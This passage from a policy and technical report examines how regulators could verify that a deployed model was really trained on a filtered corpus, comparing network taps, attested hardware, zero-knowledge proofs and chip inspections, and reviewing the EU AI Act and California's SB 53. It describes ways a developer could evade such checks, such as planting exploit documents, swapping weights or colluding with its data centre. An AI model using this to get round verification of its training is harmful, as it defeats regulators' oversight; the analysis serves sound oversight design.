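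EXIA is difficult to apply to a filtering claim because the current version works only when the verifier knows the inputs, and developers usually keep their corpus secret. If a seed fixes the order in which training will read the documents, the TEE that runs the filter could perhaps compute the expected value as it writes out the filtered corpus, though nobody seems to have tried this.

The other difficulty is who supplies the data. Huang and colleagues assume that an honest user supplies it and a malicious host may tamper with it. Here the developer may control both the data and the host. It could plant a document in the committed corpus that exploits a bug in the program reading it, and that document would count as an expected input. EXIA could then show that nothing undeclared entered, but not that the declared documents were harmless to the program, so the verifier would still want a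 small, carefully reviewed program to read them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | When available | Risk to the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs with an auditor's network tap | Estimated at 2–10% of training cost | About three years for a first deployable version | The tap handles raw traffic before hashing it |
| The same, with an attested network card | Similar | Probably sooner than the tap | Lower, if the card's firmware is sound |
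| Repeating part of the work on another maker's chips | Depends on the share repeated | Now, for small samples | A second system holds the data and weights |
| New chips built for verification | No estimate | Six to ten years, longer for open designs | Low, if the design is sound |
| Zero-knowledge proofs alone | At least 40 times the computing for answers, far more for training | Now for spot checks of answers, not for pretraining | Low, though some systems leak a little |
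| Chip inspections | Inspectors, new firmware and stored training records | Needs chips with suitable security features | Low, if inspectors see mainly hashes |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made the estimates for the tap and for new chips. They prefer a tap that the auditor owns because trusting it doesn't require trusting the developer or a chip maker. An attested network card works on existing clusters but is more vulnerable to tampering with its firmware or supply chain. They suggest the card for early adopters and the tap for any regime that has to withstand well-resourced adversaries.

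A tap also requires the developer to trust the auditor. The traffic between machines includes pieces of the model and its gradients, so the developer needs assurance that the auditor's device keeps only hashes. A design that both sides can examine would help, but building one fast enough for these cables is still an open problem. Another open problem is telling a deliberate deviation from a hardware fault that silently corrupts a number.

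Using chips from several makers prevents one compromised or dishonest maker from falsifying every attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains a drawback of spreading a system over several operators, which also applies here. When several operators run the same computation, a single honest one can reveal a discrepancy, but they all hold the secret data, so any dishonest one can leak it. Different chips also round numbers differently, which brings back the problem of choosing how large a difference between results to tolerate.

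Open chip designs would reduce dependence on the few companies that make suitable hardware. This matters most between states, since a government may not accept evidence that relies on a rival's supply chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect open designs to take longer than proprietary ones because countries would have to agree on the design.

Inspections avoid some of this waiting, but the firmware logs that Shavit proposed need security features that many chips lack. Hundreds of thousands of these chips had been sold by 2023, and some may be impossible to upgrade or locate. Inspectors could also look for physical tampering, which none of the remote methods reliably detects. Attacking hardware in a guarded data centre takes several people, any of whom might report it, although this is less reassuring if their employer ordered the attack.

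For a national regulator, the most practical arrangement now is probably to have the developer train and serve on rented TEEs in an independent data centre, log the statements outside the company, and allow unannounced inspections. Shavit notes that domestic regulators can also demand records and impose penalties. He models the developer as willing to cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter it. A foreign state has fewer powers and more reason to suspect collusion between the developer, its data centre and its government, so it would have a stronger case for waiting for a tap and proofs.

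### Private checks and public certificates

A regulator may need to see far more than a developer can safely publish. The evidence could reveal the data mix, the model's architecture and the weights. Publishing a list of the documents the filter removed would also guide readers to hazardous papers.

The regulator could instead check the evidence privately and publish a signed certificate. For F, the certificate would list the hash d750, a hash of the filter policy, the stages covered, the methods used and their known weaknesses, and an expiry date. Users could compare d750 with the hash in a TEE report or the hash of a downloaded file without seeing any training data.

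The public would then have to trust the regulator. A transparency log could stop the regulator from quietly withdrawing or replacing a certificate. The certificate could also include a hash of the full evidence file, so a court or second auditor could later confirm they had the same evidence.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce how much the regulator has to see. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the training specification stays private, and the auditor learns only the number of layers and the approximate scale. The proofs of the sampled steps are combined into a file of about 200 kilobytes, and the developer can disclose individual claims, such as the hash of the data filter, on request. The regulator could check the combined proof without receiving the architecture, but it would still have to judge whether the hashed filtering policy was adequate.

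Other governments might not accept a certificate from the developer's own government. Joint checking has precedents in arms control, such as the inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a treaty can also go decades without a verification regime, as the Biological Weapons Convention has since it entered into force in 1975.

### What present rules require

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Neither requires a developer to prove that deployed weights came from documented training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, also relies largely on self-reporting.

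The AI Act requires something closer to a filtering record. Providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including where the training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers every training stage, and providers using it are expected to name any models the new one builds on. But they identify the new model by its name and version, not by a hash. They also describe their measures against illegal content in general terms, and needn't mention a virology filter there because virology papers are legal.

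The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, has a documentation form with a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. Where such evidence is available, the form suggests a secure hash for distributed files or a web address for a service. A hash would identify released weights, but a web address doesn't show which weights are behind it, and neither connects the weights to their training data. The Code's safety chapter lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard but doesn't call for proof that the deployed model was trained on filtered data. However, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation, so it has some legal basis for checking evidence privately.

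The rules on modified models are too coarse for a filtering claim. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, later training by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, so if the developer trained F on virology papers, the result could legally still be the same model, although its documentation would need updating. Another company that modifies F normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. The relearning experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, which took about 0.06% of the original compute, roughly 600 times less than that threshold.

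SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, but they don't have to document the training data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems, including whether they cleaned or processed the data. It also covers substantial modifications such as fine-tuning but, like SB 53, doesn't require a hash.

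SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that falsely tells the public it is using F could violate this rule if it presents filtering as a protection against biological weapons. The law provides no technical means of detecting the substitution, so enforcement might depend on an employee coming forward, and SB 53 protects some employees who do.
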